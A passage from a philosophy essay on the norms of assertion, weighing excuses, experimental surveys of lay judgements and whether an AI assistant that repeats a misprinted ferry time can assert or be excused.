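Kelp and Simion (2017), in *Criticism and Blame in Action and Assertion*, try to show that assertion is like this. They begin with the card game Uno, in which a player must call "Uno!" when she plays her second-to-last card. If she doesn't, the others can fairly say, "You didn't call Uno!", even if she is blameless because nobody told her the rule.

On their account, someone who breaks a norm is blameless if she broke it to comply with a more important norm, had no control over the act, or didn't realise she was breaking it. The last two count only if the lack of control or the ignorance isn't her fault. For example, a player who promised to read the rules beforehand and didn't bother can't plead ignorance. The account also covers Gerken's small child, who has never thought about knowledge and so can't be expected to notice that she lacks it.

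Kelp and Simion then propose testing whether a norm exists by asking whether someone accused of breaking it can reply, "So what?" An Uno player can say this to the complaint "You didn't call Duo!" because Uno has no such rule. But suppose a man, like Amy, mistakes a film crew's foam for snow and says that there is snow outside. If someone tells him, "That's false!", he can't reply, "So what?" It would be much more natural for him to say, "I'm sorry. I didn't know that." Kelp and Simion conclude that cases like this, which critics use against the knowledge norm, support it.

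Ichikawa (2024), in *Prescriptive and Evaluative Norms of Assertion*, examines a later version of this argument, from Kelp and Simion's book *Sharing Knowledge* (2021), and finds a gap in it. Someone who thinks that assertion requires justification can think that other things matter too. Uno also requires each card, unless it is a wild card, to match the colour or number of the one beneath it, so a player who has correctly called "Uno!" still can't say "So what?" when the others point out that her card doesn't match. Ichikawa also notes that people can apparently criticise a speaker for asserting something she wasn't sure of, so the same reasoning might support a norm even stricter than the knowledge norm.

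A further problem with the test is that people can care about a failure that breaks no rule. A striker whose shot hits the post can't reasonably answer "You missed!" with "So what?", yet no rule of football requires shots to go in. The man who mistook foam for snow might likewise have failed without breaking a rule.

Kelp and Simion have a principled explanation of how Smith could break a norm and still be blameless. But their account of blamelessness, like Williamson's, doesn't explain why Smith should give directions.

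### Judging the speaker and judging the statement

Brown raises a related objection to the view that only knowledge counts as justified belief. She considers a brain in a vat whose experiences are exactly like those of an ordinary person. The brain believes that it has hands, and critics of the view say this belief is more than merely excusable. Littlejohn defends the view in *A justification for excuses*. He writes about belief, but much of what he says also applies to assertion.

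Littlejohn compares two people who use force in self-defence. Agnes knows that someone is attacking her. Bertrand (not the one at the Christmas party) has similar evidence and acts just as sensibly, but the person he uses force against is no threat. Littlejohn thinks that they are equally justified *as people*, since both did everything anyone could expect, but that only Agnes's *act* was justified. Bystanders should help Agnes and stop Bertrand, whose victim had a right not to be attacked and presumably has some claim on him afterwards.

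On this view, people who think well of the brain in the vat are right about the brain but would be wrong to think the same of its belief. Schechter raises a related worry about assertion. On the prevailing view, the knowledge norm sets a standard for assertions, not speakers, but it is speakers who have excuses, so it isn't clear how an excuse could explain why an *assertion* seems proper. He doesn't press the worry, because defenders can answer that people's intuitions don't reliably distinguish the speaker from what she said.

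Littlejohn also thinks critics underrate excuses because they have the wrong examples in mind, such as drugs, brainwashing and infancy, which are closer to exemptions. A person with an excuse in the narrow sense has responded to the reasons that mattered, weighed them sensibly and handled risk well, so it is a mistake to call the excuse "mere".

A bystander's duty to intervene is weaker evidence of wrongdoing in the ferry case. A harbour official who overheard the clerk saying 18:40 ought to interrupt her, but he ought also to stop a traveller who was about to step onto a rotten pier, and that traveller wouldn't be breaking any rule. Bertrand's act is wrong because his victim has a right not to be attacked. It is much less clear that a traveller has a right never to be given a wrong ferry time by someone who has taken proper care.

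Littlejohn's account is, however, useful for thinking about risk. Brown asked how probable it must be that someone is complying with a norm before she has an excuse for breaking it. A probability of 0.52 seems too low and 0.99 too demanding. Littlejohn answers that the threshold depends on how bad the two mistakes are. For a speaker, these would be stating something she doesn't know and withholding something she does know.

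If stating something she doesn't know is as bad as withholding something she knows, a clerk should answer whenever she is more likely than not to know. Suppose instead that the first mistake is three times as bad. If *p* is the probability that she knows, the expected badness of answering is 3 × (1 − *p*) and that of withholding is *p*, so she should answer only if *p* is above 0.75. A wrong answer about the last ferry could strand a traveller overnight, which is worse than having to look up the time, so the clerk should want better evidence about the ferry than about the date the harbour opened.

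### Excuses as a positive standing

In *Epistemic Normativity and the Justification-Excuse Distinction*, Cameron Boult discusses what he calls the "excuses are not enough" objection, which is much the same as Brown's complaint. He thinks a defender of a demanding norm must show that having an excuse is good enough to explain why people approve of the brain in the vat. The defender's account must also avoid Gerken's complaint that it is an ad hoc way to rescue the norm.

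Boult answers that an excuse of this kind is a positive standing. A person earns it by exercising a real cognitive ability, such as sight, hearing, memory or reasoning, to do what someone disposed to comply with the norm would do. This standing is an excuse because its value derives from the value of complying with the norm. The brain in the vat has it because it forms beliefs in ways that would lead to the truth in a normal environment.

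This helps with Jones, because he and twin Jones both read the clock well and so can earn the same credit for it. But earning that credit doesn't give either of them a duty to tell anyone the time. Boult could add that people who exercise such abilities ought to share the results when someone needs them. The more he adds, though, the harder it becomes to say how this standing differs from permission. He briefly considers whether the right status might be neither a justification nor an excuse, but finds it hard to think what it would be.

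### Truth as a goal

A simpler explanation of why people care about a blameless falsehood is that speakers aim at truth but don't need it for permission to speak. McKinnon (2012) defends a view of this kind in *Reasonable Assertions*. Her opening example is very like the wrong timetable. Ben, a colleague, asks when the department meeting starts, and the speaker tells him 3:30, the usual time and the one on the memo. Someone has just moved the meeting to 4:00, but notice hasn't gone out yet. It seems that the speaker should take the statement back if she finds out, and that nobody can blame her for making it.

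McKinnon explains both reactions by distinguishing the goal of a practice from its norms, which are rules for pursuing the goal sensibly. In hockey, the goal is to score, and a reasonable norm is to take the shot most likely to go in. A player who takes that shot and misses has followed the norm but hasn't achieved the goal.

McKinnon also compares assertion with betting. Suppose you can pay £10 for a bet that returns £25 if a fair coin lands heads. You would get back £12.50 on average, so it is a good bet even if the coin lands tails. Likewise, she thinks an assertion can be proper even if it turns out to be false, provided there were adequate reasons for it. How good the reasons must be depends on the context, including what is at stake.

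This account fits Smith's three days. His best-supported answer is the same each day, so he ought to give the same directions each day, and he needs no excuse on Tuesday, though it would have been better if the directions had been right. The account also explains why the man who mistook foam for snow can't say "So what?", since he was trying to be right and failed.

McKinnon's case against factive norms is less convincing. She argues that a norm has to guide action, and that "Assert only what is true" gives a speaker no more guidance than "Score!" gives a hockey player. But many ordinary rules, such as speed limits, don't include instructions for complying with them, and a careful driver with a faulty speedometer can still break the speed limit. So truth could be merely the goal of assertion, but it could also be a requirement that speakers sometimes fail to meet through bad luck.

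Others keep the knowledge requirement but limit what it applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Adler's version, in which a "proper" assertion requires knowledge but a "warranted" one requires only full belief.

In *Sharing Knowledge*, Kelp and Simion distinguish rules about which assertions are permissible from standards for which assertions are good. They keep the knowledge norm as a rule of permission, and they count an assertion as good if it is disposed to produce knowledge in hearers when it functions normally in normal conditions.

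Ichikawa finds the distinction promising but doubts that assertion has only one such standard. A sweater can be warm but unflattering, and there is no point in insisting that it is simply good or bad. Producing true beliefs is another plausible function of assertion. The answer based on the wrong timetable failed to produce a true belief, but it might still be good by Kelp and Simion's standard, since an accurate report of an official page normally gives people knowledge, and a misprint is arguably not a normal condition.

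Kelp and Simion argue that the knowledge norm is worth enforcing because it raises the share of assertions that give hearers knowledge. Ichikawa finds this plausible, though not conclusive. Suppose a clerk makes 100 statements, 90 of which give someone knowledge. If she learns to hold back five of the other ten, her rate rises to about 95 per cent. But she can hold back only statements she can recognise as doubtful. The argument is therefore a good reason to discourage inventing birthdays, but a much weaker reason to reprimand a clerk for repeating a misprint she had no reason to doubt.

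### Whether assertion has its own norm at all

Schechter thinks that speakers should say whatever is most helpful and that no further norm applies specifically to assertion, so he doesn't want to replace the knowledge norm with a weaker one. On his view, a physics tutor can properly tell a beginner something strictly false if all the qualifications would only confuse her.

Schechter also imagines Robinson, who believes through wishful thinking that there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa. When asked whether there is life beyond Earth, Robinson says there is. Schechter thinks Robinson should say so, since he believes it, and that his only mistake is believing it. Schechter admits that few philosophers agree. If he were right, the clerk who ignored the harbour notice would also be speaking properly, as long as she had convinced herself that the ferry left at 18:40.

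Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, also does without a special norm, but he can still fault what Robinson says. On his account, someone who sincerely asserts something is acting on a belief, and people shouldn't act on beliefs that are faulty in terms of evidence or knowledge. Philosophers still have to decide whether a well-supported false belief is faulty in this way, so the old dispute continues in a new form. The account may not apply to an AI assistant, which can't act on faulty beliefs if it has none.

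### What this means for the wrong timetable

The last ferry left at 18:10, and given the facts, the assistant should have told the traveller so. But the operator's page said 18:40, and the assistant was right to pass that time on given what it had read. An assistant that refused to repeat times from official pages would be useless to nearly every traveller.

It would have been better still to say, "The operator's page gives 18:40." This is true despite the misprint, so if the assistant can have beliefs and knowledge at all, it could satisfy all four norms by saying it. It also tells the traveller where to check. But the traveller would probably still turn up at 18:30 and find the boat gone.

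Suppose the assistant gave the flat answer and the traveller missed the boat. Whether this was an excused violation or a permitted error, someone should give the traveller the right time and tell the ferry company about its page. The assistant should also retract its answer if it learns of the misprint. The two views differ only on whether it would be accurate for the assistant to add that it shouldn't have given that answer.

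If the answer was an excused violation, the traveller has a legitimate criticism, and an apology would be fitting even if nobody strictly owed him one. If it was a permitted error, "sorry" would express regret and nothing more. (It is a separate question whether a chatbot can apologise in either sense.)

The same is partly true of making amends. Littlejohn's treatment of Bertrand suggests that the victim of an excused wrong may have a claim against the person who wronged him. If the assistant broke no rule, the traveller's complaint is more naturally against the ferry company. But people sometimes have to pay for damage they were allowed to cause. Someone who breaks down a neighbour's fence to stop a fire from spreading may have done the right thing and still have to replace the fence.

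A developer also doesn't need to settle the dispute before improving the assistant. Whether the answer was a violation or a permitted error that fell short of the goal, she has a reason to prevent more like it, perhaps by having the assistant check a second source. Whether that check is worth adding depends mostly on how often official pages are wrong, how much harm the errors do, and how much work the extra search takes.

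The choice matters more when she grades the assistant's answers. If she treats every false statement as a violation, the wrong timetable gets the same mark as the invented birthday unless she adds a second column for excuses. If she grades by whether the assistant had adequate reasons, one column is enough to tell them apart, but she needs another to record that the traveller missed his boat.

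## How people judge reasonable false statements

So far, philosophers in this dispute have relied heavily on their own reactions to cases like the wrong timetable. Since 2013, several researchers have asked people with no stake in the argument about such cases. The answers vary a great deal with the wording of the questions, and much of the disagreement is now about what the different wordings measure.

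### Maria's missing watch

John Turri reported the first experiments in *The test of truth* (2013). He recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They read a story about Maria, who collects watches. She owns too many to remember, so she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. Maria checks the inventory, which lists one.

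Turri recruited 66 people for the first experiment and gave each of them one of two endings of the story. Either the inventory was right, or this was one of the rare cases where it was wrong and Maria had no such watch. He then asked them, yes or no, whether Maria should tell her guest that she has one. Only 3 per cent said no when the inventory was right, compared with about 80 per cent when it was wrong, even though Maria had exactly the same evidence both times.

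People in that experiment had first answered a question about whether the watch was in the collection, which might have made them think too much about the truth. So Turri gave the false ending to 92 new people and varied the earlier question. Of those first asked whether Maria had the watch, 86 per cent said she shouldn't claim to have it. The figure was 80 per cent among those asked no earlier question and 68 per cent among those first asked whether her belief was reasonable.

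He also checked whether people were just worried about the consequences of a mistake. Among another 105 people, 71 per cent said no when a curious neighbour asked, 65 per cent when an insurance appraiser asked, and 74 per cent when a federal prosecutor asked. The differences were not statistically significant.

The opposition was fairly mild, though. A group of 100 people rated their agreement on a seven-point scale, which Turri coded from −3 to +3. On average, they agreed strongly that Maria should make the true statement (2.26) but disagreed slightly that she should make the false one (−0.66).

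In another experiment, 116 people chose Maria's reply from seven options, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". When the inventory was right, they most often chose a flat statement that agreed with it. When it was wrong, they most often had Maria say that it was "probably" right, and a surprising number wanted her to contradict it.

That last answer is strange advice, because Maria has just read that she owns the watch and could deny it only by ignoring her evidence. Like the neighbour who knew that Smith's route was closed, the people who chose this answer were apparently using information that Maria didn't have.

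### Denying that a rule was broken

Turri also tried to explain why so many philosophers have the opposite intuition. He gave 65 people a story about either a driver or a speaker. Doreen is driving at 60 miles per hour in a 55 zone because a mechanic has accidentally made her speedometer inaccurate, and it reads 55. Robert tells his dinner guests that there is an 1804 silver dollar in his library, unaware that a thief has just taken it. Almost everyone said that Doreen and Robert shouldn't be criticised. But only 49 per cent said that Doreen's speed was incorrect in any sense, and 46 per cent said this of Robert's statement.

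The result for Doreen is the surprising one, because everyone whose answers Turri counted had just agreed that she was driving above the speed limit. When people see that someone broke a rule blamelessly, they tend to deny that she broke it, which Turri calls excuse validation.

Turri and Blouw, in *Excuse Validation* (2015), tested the effect in seven experiments. In one, 153 people read about a blameless breach in baking, farming, driving, chess or assertion. The chess player takes 45 seconds over a move when the limit is 30, because a rival has tampered with his copy of the rules. Overall, 92 per cent said that the person in the story shouldn't be criticised, and only half said that the person had acted incorrectly in any sense. Turri and Blouw asked 150 other people simply whether the person broke the rules, and 56 per cent said yes.

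Another 95 people read a version of the chess story that left out the details of the tampering, and all but two said that the player broke the rules. So people weren't just reluctant to accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

Turri and Blouw argue that "She broke the rules" sounds like an accusation, so people reject it to avoid being unfair. If so, people should be willing to report the breach when they can also excuse it. When 58 people had to choose between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91 per cent chose the first.

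One of their stories closely resembles the case of the wrong timetable. Andrew, a ship's technician, sends the wrong signal because his copy of the rule manual contains a misprint. Of 71 people, 45 per cent said that he broke the rules, about the same whether the mistake started a war or meant that someone had to update a database by hand. But 75 per cent then said that he *unintentionally* broke the rules. Twenty-nine of the 71 said both that he hadn't broken the rules and that he had broken them unintentionally.

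This effect would protect factive norms from unfavourable surveys. Suppose most people say that the clerk who repeats a misprint breaks no rule. A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that half of them would say the same about a speeding driver, so their answers are poor evidence about the rules. Turri uses the effect this way to dismiss the critics' intuitions in *Objections and Replies*, a chapter of his 2016 book on the knowledge norm. Benton makes a similar reply.

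Turri also argued that the effect supports a factive norm. People gave nearly the same answers about Robert as about Doreen, and he thought the best explanation was that Robert, too, had broken a rule. This argument is weaker because, as Kneer and Marsili point out in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, "correct" can mean "true", so some people may have called Robert's statement incorrect just because it was false.

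The word "unintentionally" raises a similar doubt. Turri and Blouw say the choice they offered was about breaking the rules, but Turri later describes the question about Robert, the coin collector, as whether he had "unintentionally made a false statement". If that was the wording, the answers don't support factive norms, because everyone can agree that Robert said something false without meaning to and still disagree about whether saying it broke a rule.

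### Asking what a speaker is permitted to say

In *The norm of assertion* (2018), Kneer suspected that "should" was the wrong word to use, because a norm of assertion is supposed to settle what speakers are permitted to say. If you should wear a suit to a wedding, you are permitted to wear one, but you may also be permitted to wear jeans even if it isn't true that you should.

In Kneer's first experiment, 337 people read a story about June, who is at a station when a friend asks her the time over the phone. The platform clock says 5.30. In one version the clock is working, in another it stopped weeks ago but happens to be right, and in a third it has stopped and the time is really 4.18. Kneer asked whether June "should say" that it is 5.30, whether she "is permitted to say" it, or whether it is "appropriate" for her to say it. Each person saw one version of the story and one wording of the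 question. When the time was really 4.18, 65 per cent said June should say 5.30, and 85 per cent said it was permitted or appropriate.

Kneer got similar results from 350 people with a story about Bob, whose friend Jill drove an American car for years. Bob doesn't know that she has replaced it with a German one. 65 per cent said that Bob should tell his wife that Jill drives an American car, and 90 per cent said that it would be appropriate for him to do so.

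Like the lucky timetable, the stopped clock that happens to be right tests the knowledge norm separately from the truth norm. Only about a third of people said June knew the time, but well over 90 per cent approved of her stating it, whichever wording they saw. Turri had found that judgements about knowledge and assertion match in cases like this, but in some of those experiments people had to judge both in a single answer, such as "didn't know, but should say it". Kneer objects that this combination suggests the speaker had no good reason for her belief, which might deter people from choosing it, so he asked about knowledge and assertion separately.

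In 2021 Kneer compared the United States, Germany and Japan. Kneer and Marsili report that people in all three countries tended to accept false statements that had good grounds, but not statements with poor grounds. The tolerance for reasonable mistakes is therefore less likely to be peculiar to American English.

Reuter and Brössel (2018), in *No Knowledge Required*, reused the Maria case but removed the sentence saying she knew the inventory wasn't perfect, because they thought it might make her belief seem poorly justified. They also objected to the word "should", which can mean that a norm requires something or only that it would serve the person's aims. They illustrate this with the false-belief test that Gerken mentions, in which someone puts an object in a box and leaves, and another person moves it while she is away. In one sense she shouldn't look in the original box when she comes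 back, because she won't find the object there, but looking there wouldn't break any norm.

Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, reports how people answered two versions of a question about Maria. When the question used "should", about 69 per cent said that Maria shouldn't tell her guest she has the watch, and 19 per cent said she should. When Reuter and Brössel asked instead, in the past tense, whether she was permitted to, 77 per cent said she was and 14 per cent said she wasn't.

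### Two readings of "should"

Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, repeated Turri's first experiment almost word for word and asked people what they had meant by their answers. Graham reports the results. Of 202 people, 180 said that Maria shouldn't tell her guest she has the watch. Half of these 180 picked as many reasons as they liked from a list of three. Ninety-one per cent said that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth if she did, and only 10 per cent said that she would violate the norms of conversation. The other half had to choose a single answer. Of these, 64 per cent said that she would fail in her intention without necessarily violating a rule, and 35 per cent said that she would fail in her intention and violate a rule.

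So most people seem to have been advising Maria on how to achieve her aim. They knew that she wanted to say something true and that this statement was false. But in the second set of answers, a sizeable minority did think she would be breaking a rule.

Marsili and Wiegmann then changed the tense. In their new story, Maria has already told her guest that she has the watch, so people can only judge what she did rather than advise her. Now 82 per cent agreed that she *should have* told her guest this. Among others, who saw the negative version of the statement, 73 per cent disagreed that she should *not* have said it.

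The table gives the share of people who favoured the false statement under each wording.

| Experiment | Story | Question | Favoured the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turri | Maria's watch | Should she tell her guest? | About 20% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Maria's watch | Should she tell her guest? | 19% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann | Maria's watch | Should she tell her guest? | 11% |
| Kneer | June's clock | Should she say it? | 65% |
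| Kneer | Jill's car | Should Bob say it? | 65% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Maria's watch | Was she permitted to tell her guest? | 77% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann | Maria's watch | Should she have told her guest? | 82% |
| Kneer | June's clock | Is it permitted or appropriate? | 85% |
| Kneer | Jill's car | Is it appropriate? | 90% |

The two readings of "should" explain a lot of this, but not all of it. Kneer also used "should" in the present tense, and most people still approved of June's and Bob's false statements, so the stories must matter too. The sentence about the imperfect inventory can't be the whole explanation, because Marsili and Wiegmann left it out and 89 per cent of people were still against Maria making the statement. Perhaps it matters that Maria could look for the watch, while June has no obvious way to check the clock, but this is a guess.

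Turri discusses whether "should" might mark something weaker than permission. He imagines a crowded government office where an older woman with a sore hip asks you to swap queue tickets, which would make you wait about ten minutes longer. Refusing would be bad, but you would be within your rights. Turri once suggested that reasonable false assertions were like this. He gave up the idea mainly because of excuse validation, which seems to occur when someone has done something forbidden. His interpretation of "should" therefore depends partly on whether people are excusing a breach when they approve of a reasonable false assertion.

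Turri has also tried to rule out other readings of the "should" in his question. In the two experiments in *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), people rated an assertion's truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly, and its truth best predicted whether they thought the speaker should make it. This is good evidence that they weren't just judging manners or morals. But truth would also be the best predictor if people were judging whether the speaker would achieve her aim of telling the truth.

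In *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, his reply to Reuter and Brössel, Turri reports that he failed to replicate their finding and objects that their story was less similar to his than they claimed. One difference was that Maria had already spoken in their version. Kneer and Marsili accept this, but think that Marsili and Wiegmann's later experiments, which deliberately varied the tense, have resolved the worry.

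But I think the change of tense raises another difficulty, because asking what Maria *should have* said invites people to imagine her situation at the time, when she had only the inventory to go on. Defenders of factive norms could therefore accept the 82 per cent and say that it measures secondary propriety, not primary. They would find this harder to say about "permitted", the word many of them use to state the norm.

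### Offering people the excuse

If people call Maria's statement permissible only because they are excusing her, they should change their answer when they can say that she broke a rule by accident, as people did with Andrew. Marsili and Wiegmann therefore asked the 155 people who had approved of Maria's statement, in either version, whether she had inadvertently violated the rules of conversation or hadn't violated them, given that she had the best reasons to believe what she said. According to Graham, 139 of them (90 per cent) chose the second answer.

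Awkward wording makes this result less decisive than it looks. Many of these people had just agreed that Maria *should* have told her guest about the watch, and were then asked why. "Because she violated the rules, but did so inadvertently" is hardly a reason why she should have done it, and some people may have rejected that answer because it made little sense.

Another of Marsili and Wiegmann's experiments was fairer. People first chose whether Maria should not have told her guest she had the watch or whether it was permissible for her to do so, and 76 per cent chose "permissible". These people then chose between two reasons. The first, which is non-factive, was that Maria's responsibility was to answer on the evidence available to her, so she did the right thing. The second was that her responsibility was to say the truth, but she was excusable for getting it wrong. The first reason was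 chosen by 74 per cent, so about 56 per cent of everyone in the experiment both called the statement permissible and gave a non-factive reason. That is still a majority, but a much smaller one than the earlier test suggested.

Kneer and Marsili also argue from the size of the effect. Excuse validation leads roughly half of people to deny a breach, whereas well over half approve of reasonable false assertions. But Turri and Blouw asked whether people had broken the rules or acted incorrectly, not whether Doreen was *permitted* to drive at 60. Perhaps more than half of participants would have said she was, given what her speedometer showed. Asking the same question about speeding and about assertion would make the comparison much more informative.

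Kneer also tested for excuses in 2018 with a story about Julie, who tells her husband that there is yoghurt in the fridge. Kneer asked 297 people about her statement, including whether anyone could reproach her for it. If people approved of assertions only to excuse the speaker, judgements about reproach should explain why they approved of Julie's statement in some versions of the story and not in others. Kneer and Marsili report that judgements about reproach didn't explain this difference, while judgements about whether she had good reason for her belief explained nearly all of it. Julie's statement is false in only one version, where she bought sour cream through inattention. The experiment is therefore good evidence about lucky truths and careless mistakes, but it didn't include a well-grounded falsehood.

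Kneer and Marsili describe experiments by Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) on the reputations of speakers who sound confident. These speakers lost some credibility when they said something true on poor grounds, but not when they said something false on good grounds. This fits a justified-belief norm well. A defender of the knowledge norm can again reply that people are responding to secondary propriety, since a sensible listener would keep trusting a careful speaker who was unlucky once.

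The surveys no longer support factive norms as they seemed to in 2013. When asked whether a reasonable false assertion is permissible, most people say it is, and most of those people don't describe it as an excused breach. But in the fairer test a quarter of them do, and whatever surveys find, a philosopher who separates primary from secondary propriety can still deny that people are judging primary propriety.

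### When the speaker is a machine

The speakers in all these stories are human. Kneer has also written about robots that lie and, with Stuart, about blame for artificial agents, but those are different questions. A liar says something she believes to be false, which didn't happen with the wrong timetable. Blame is a poor guide to whether someone broke a norm. Nearly everyone agreed that Andrew shouldn't be criticised, but they split almost evenly over whether he had broken the rules.

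A study could easily put an AI assistant in June's place. One group would read about a person and another about an assistant. The statement would be either true or false, and the speaker's grounds for it either good or poor. Participants would then say whether the speaker was permitted to make the statement, and could add that the speaker had broken a rule unintentionally.

The results might help settle the argument about human speakers. On Turri and Blouw's account, people deny that a rule was broken because they don't want to accuse someone unfairly. They may be less reluctant to accuse software. If they said the assistant broke a rule but denied that a person with the same evidence did, that would suggest they had been protecting the person's feelings. If they accepted the statement from both, excuse validation would seem a less likely explanation.

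Such an experiment would need careful wording. People could easily take "The assistant should not have said 18:40" to mean that the product didn't do what its owner wanted, as when someone says that a kettle shouldn't leak. They might take "permitted" to mean allowed by the developer or the law. And if people judged the assistant more strictly than a clerk, it might be because they expect a computer to check more sources. The experimenters would have to tell them exactly what the assistant had read and whether it could have looked anywhere else.

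## Whether a language model can have an excuse

The clerk who repeats a misprint can have an excuse because she is someone people could blame. If she had made up the ferry time, the traveller could fairly be angry with her, but the misprint makes his anger unfair. Nobody could blame a station departure board for showing the wrong time, so there is no blame for an excuse to remove.

An AI assistant might resemble the clerk, the board, or something in between. Philosophers disagree about which, mainly because they disagree about what it takes to assert something.

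### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first condition. A model trained further for correctness may meet the first but still fails the second.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on being open to sanction:

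1. People keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, because users can learn how reliable a particular chatbot is. Some may meet the second, because people's ratings of their answers shape them during training. Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots fail the third, and they illustrate why that condition matters with a thermometer that has a button for people to press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but it doesn't seem to assert anything, and pressing the button doesn't seem to punish it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it, and they see little reason to think that current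 chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

The third condition seems to require only that the speaker be the kind of being who could lose something. A stranger who gives wrong directions and then leaves town would meet it, even though she loses nothing by it.

If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the assistant with the wrong timetable neither broke the norm of assertion nor has an excuse, because it doesn't take part in the practice at all. It is further outside than Ruth's six-year-old son, who is exempt from blame for his promise but will grow into someone who can make one. The assistant's freedom from blame also has nothing to do with the ferry operator's page. The assistant that invented a birthday is free from blame for the same reason, so anyone who thinks its answer was worse can't mean that it was more blameworthy.

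### Caring about the listener

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He is interested in assertion as a way of passing on knowledge, and he thinks it depends on what he calls discursive respect. A speaker has discursive respect if she is disposed to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. His argument has six steps:

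1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of it.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that successful human assertions typically do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't assert.

The second step relies on a claim about fairness. If two people are working on something together and only one takes the other's aims into account, the one who doesn't is "mooching". So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them respect in return. Almotahari holds that users owe chatbots no such respect, and infers that chatbots don't have discursive respect for users.

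This argument will persuade only people who are already confident about what we owe chatbots. Someone who thought that an assistant weighed the traveller's aims could reason in the opposite direction and conclude that the traveller owed it some respect. Almotahari also uses "assertion" more narrowly than many philosophers do, and he accepts that others might apply the word more widely.

He suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks, which people can learn from even though clocks don't tell them things the way a person does. If so, the assistant with the wrong timetable is like a clock that someone has set wrong. The wrong setting explains the clock's error but doesn't give the clock an excuse.

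### Partial speakers

Butlin and Viebahn conclude that chatbots can't assert, and so does Almotahari. Williams and Bayne think the ability to assert comes in degrees. When a toddler answers "Zoo!" to a question about her day, it is unclear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, and she is worse than an adult at keeping track of what her listener believes. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and compare it to the few hesitant steps a child takes before she can properly walk. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too.

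Part of their evidence is how chatbots behave. Chatbots can often defend a statement, give reasons for it and take it back when someone shows that it is unsupported. They also seem to switch between stating facts, asking questions, giving warnings and making up stories.

Other evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Williams and Bayne describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two of Meta's LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Williams and Bayne take this as a sign of something at least somewhat like belief, though other researchers have urged caution about studies of this kind.

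They likewise treat meeting two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions as a reason to call chatbots partial asserters rather than to rule them out. The thermometer meets the same two, but it can't explain its readings or do anything else that speakers do.

Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, say that asserting, like promising and betting, is qualitative rather than quantitative, which would rule out partial assertions. But it would be odd if every child went straight from not asserting at all to asserting fully.

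Williams and Bayne write about assertion, but their idea can extend to excuses. An adult who tells a toddler "That's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" is correcting her without blaming her. A nine-year-old who tells a visitor that the museum shuts at six might get a mild telling-off if he made it up, but not if he read it on a sign that was wrong. The sign gives him a real excuse, even though he would only have been in a little trouble without it.

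If assistants are partly answerable in this way, the operator's page gives the assistant a similarly modest excuse, and the invented birthday deserves some criticism. The distinction between excused and unexcused falsehoods would then apply to the assistant itself, which is impossible if chatbots are outside the practice.

The features of a full speaker don't all develop together. A chatbot can explain its statements much better than a toddler, but a toddler has interests of her own. A chatbot may be partly answerable if being answerable depends on responding to reasons, but if it depends on having something to lose, a chatbot could improve in every other way and still not be answerable at all. Correction may also do less for a chatbot than for a toddler, because a chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next could give another traveller the same wrong time an hour later.

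A more radical option is to change the theory of assertion. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever predict that existing theories will prove too centred on humans, and that a more abstract notion of assertion could fit machine-learning systems. They don't develop such a notion, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a real category. Even if someone did, the result might show only that an assistant can assert, not that anyone could blame it for what it asserts.

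### Speaking for someone else

Perhaps the assistant is only a mouthpiece, an idea Williams and Bayne trace to Philip Nickel. In 2013, Nickel described a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She asks for the flour, but he is responsible for the request. Nickel held that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all".

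If the real speaker is the company running the assistant, then the company needs an excuse, and it can't use the clerk's. The clerk reasonably thought she knew when the last ferry left, whereas nobody at the company had thought about the ferry. The company would have to say that it had built an assistant that looks up times on official pages and usually gets them right. That would be an excuse for a general policy, and it would be weaker if the company knew that the assistant also made up birthdays.

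Nobody at the company would know the time of the ferry even when the page was right. A true answer would therefore also break the knowledge norm, unless a company can know things through its software.

Williams and Bayne object to the mouthpiece view first because it is often unclear who the speaker is supposed to be. Their second objection is that a chatbot generates its answer without anyone choosing the words. The father wanted flour, someone decided on the recorded message "Please mind the gap", and your brother wrote the text that a phone reads aloud, but nobody wanted to tell this traveller that the ferry left at 18:40.

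The view works better for Green and Michel's example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses whatever the system issues. A ferry company that put an assistant on its own website might be in a similar position. But when a general-purpose assistant answers from the ferry company's page, the developer hasn't obviously endorsed the answer, and the ferry company may not know that the assistant exists. A court can still decide who has to pay without settling whose assertion it was.

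Butlin and Viebahn raise the other objection, pointing out that speaking for someone can mean two things. A person who reads out a script only passes on somebody else's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can criticise her for getting that wrong. An assistant that searches the web and composes an answer seems to do more than read out a script. But if it is like the spokesperson, it needs the abilities that the mouthpiece view was supposed to make unnecessary.

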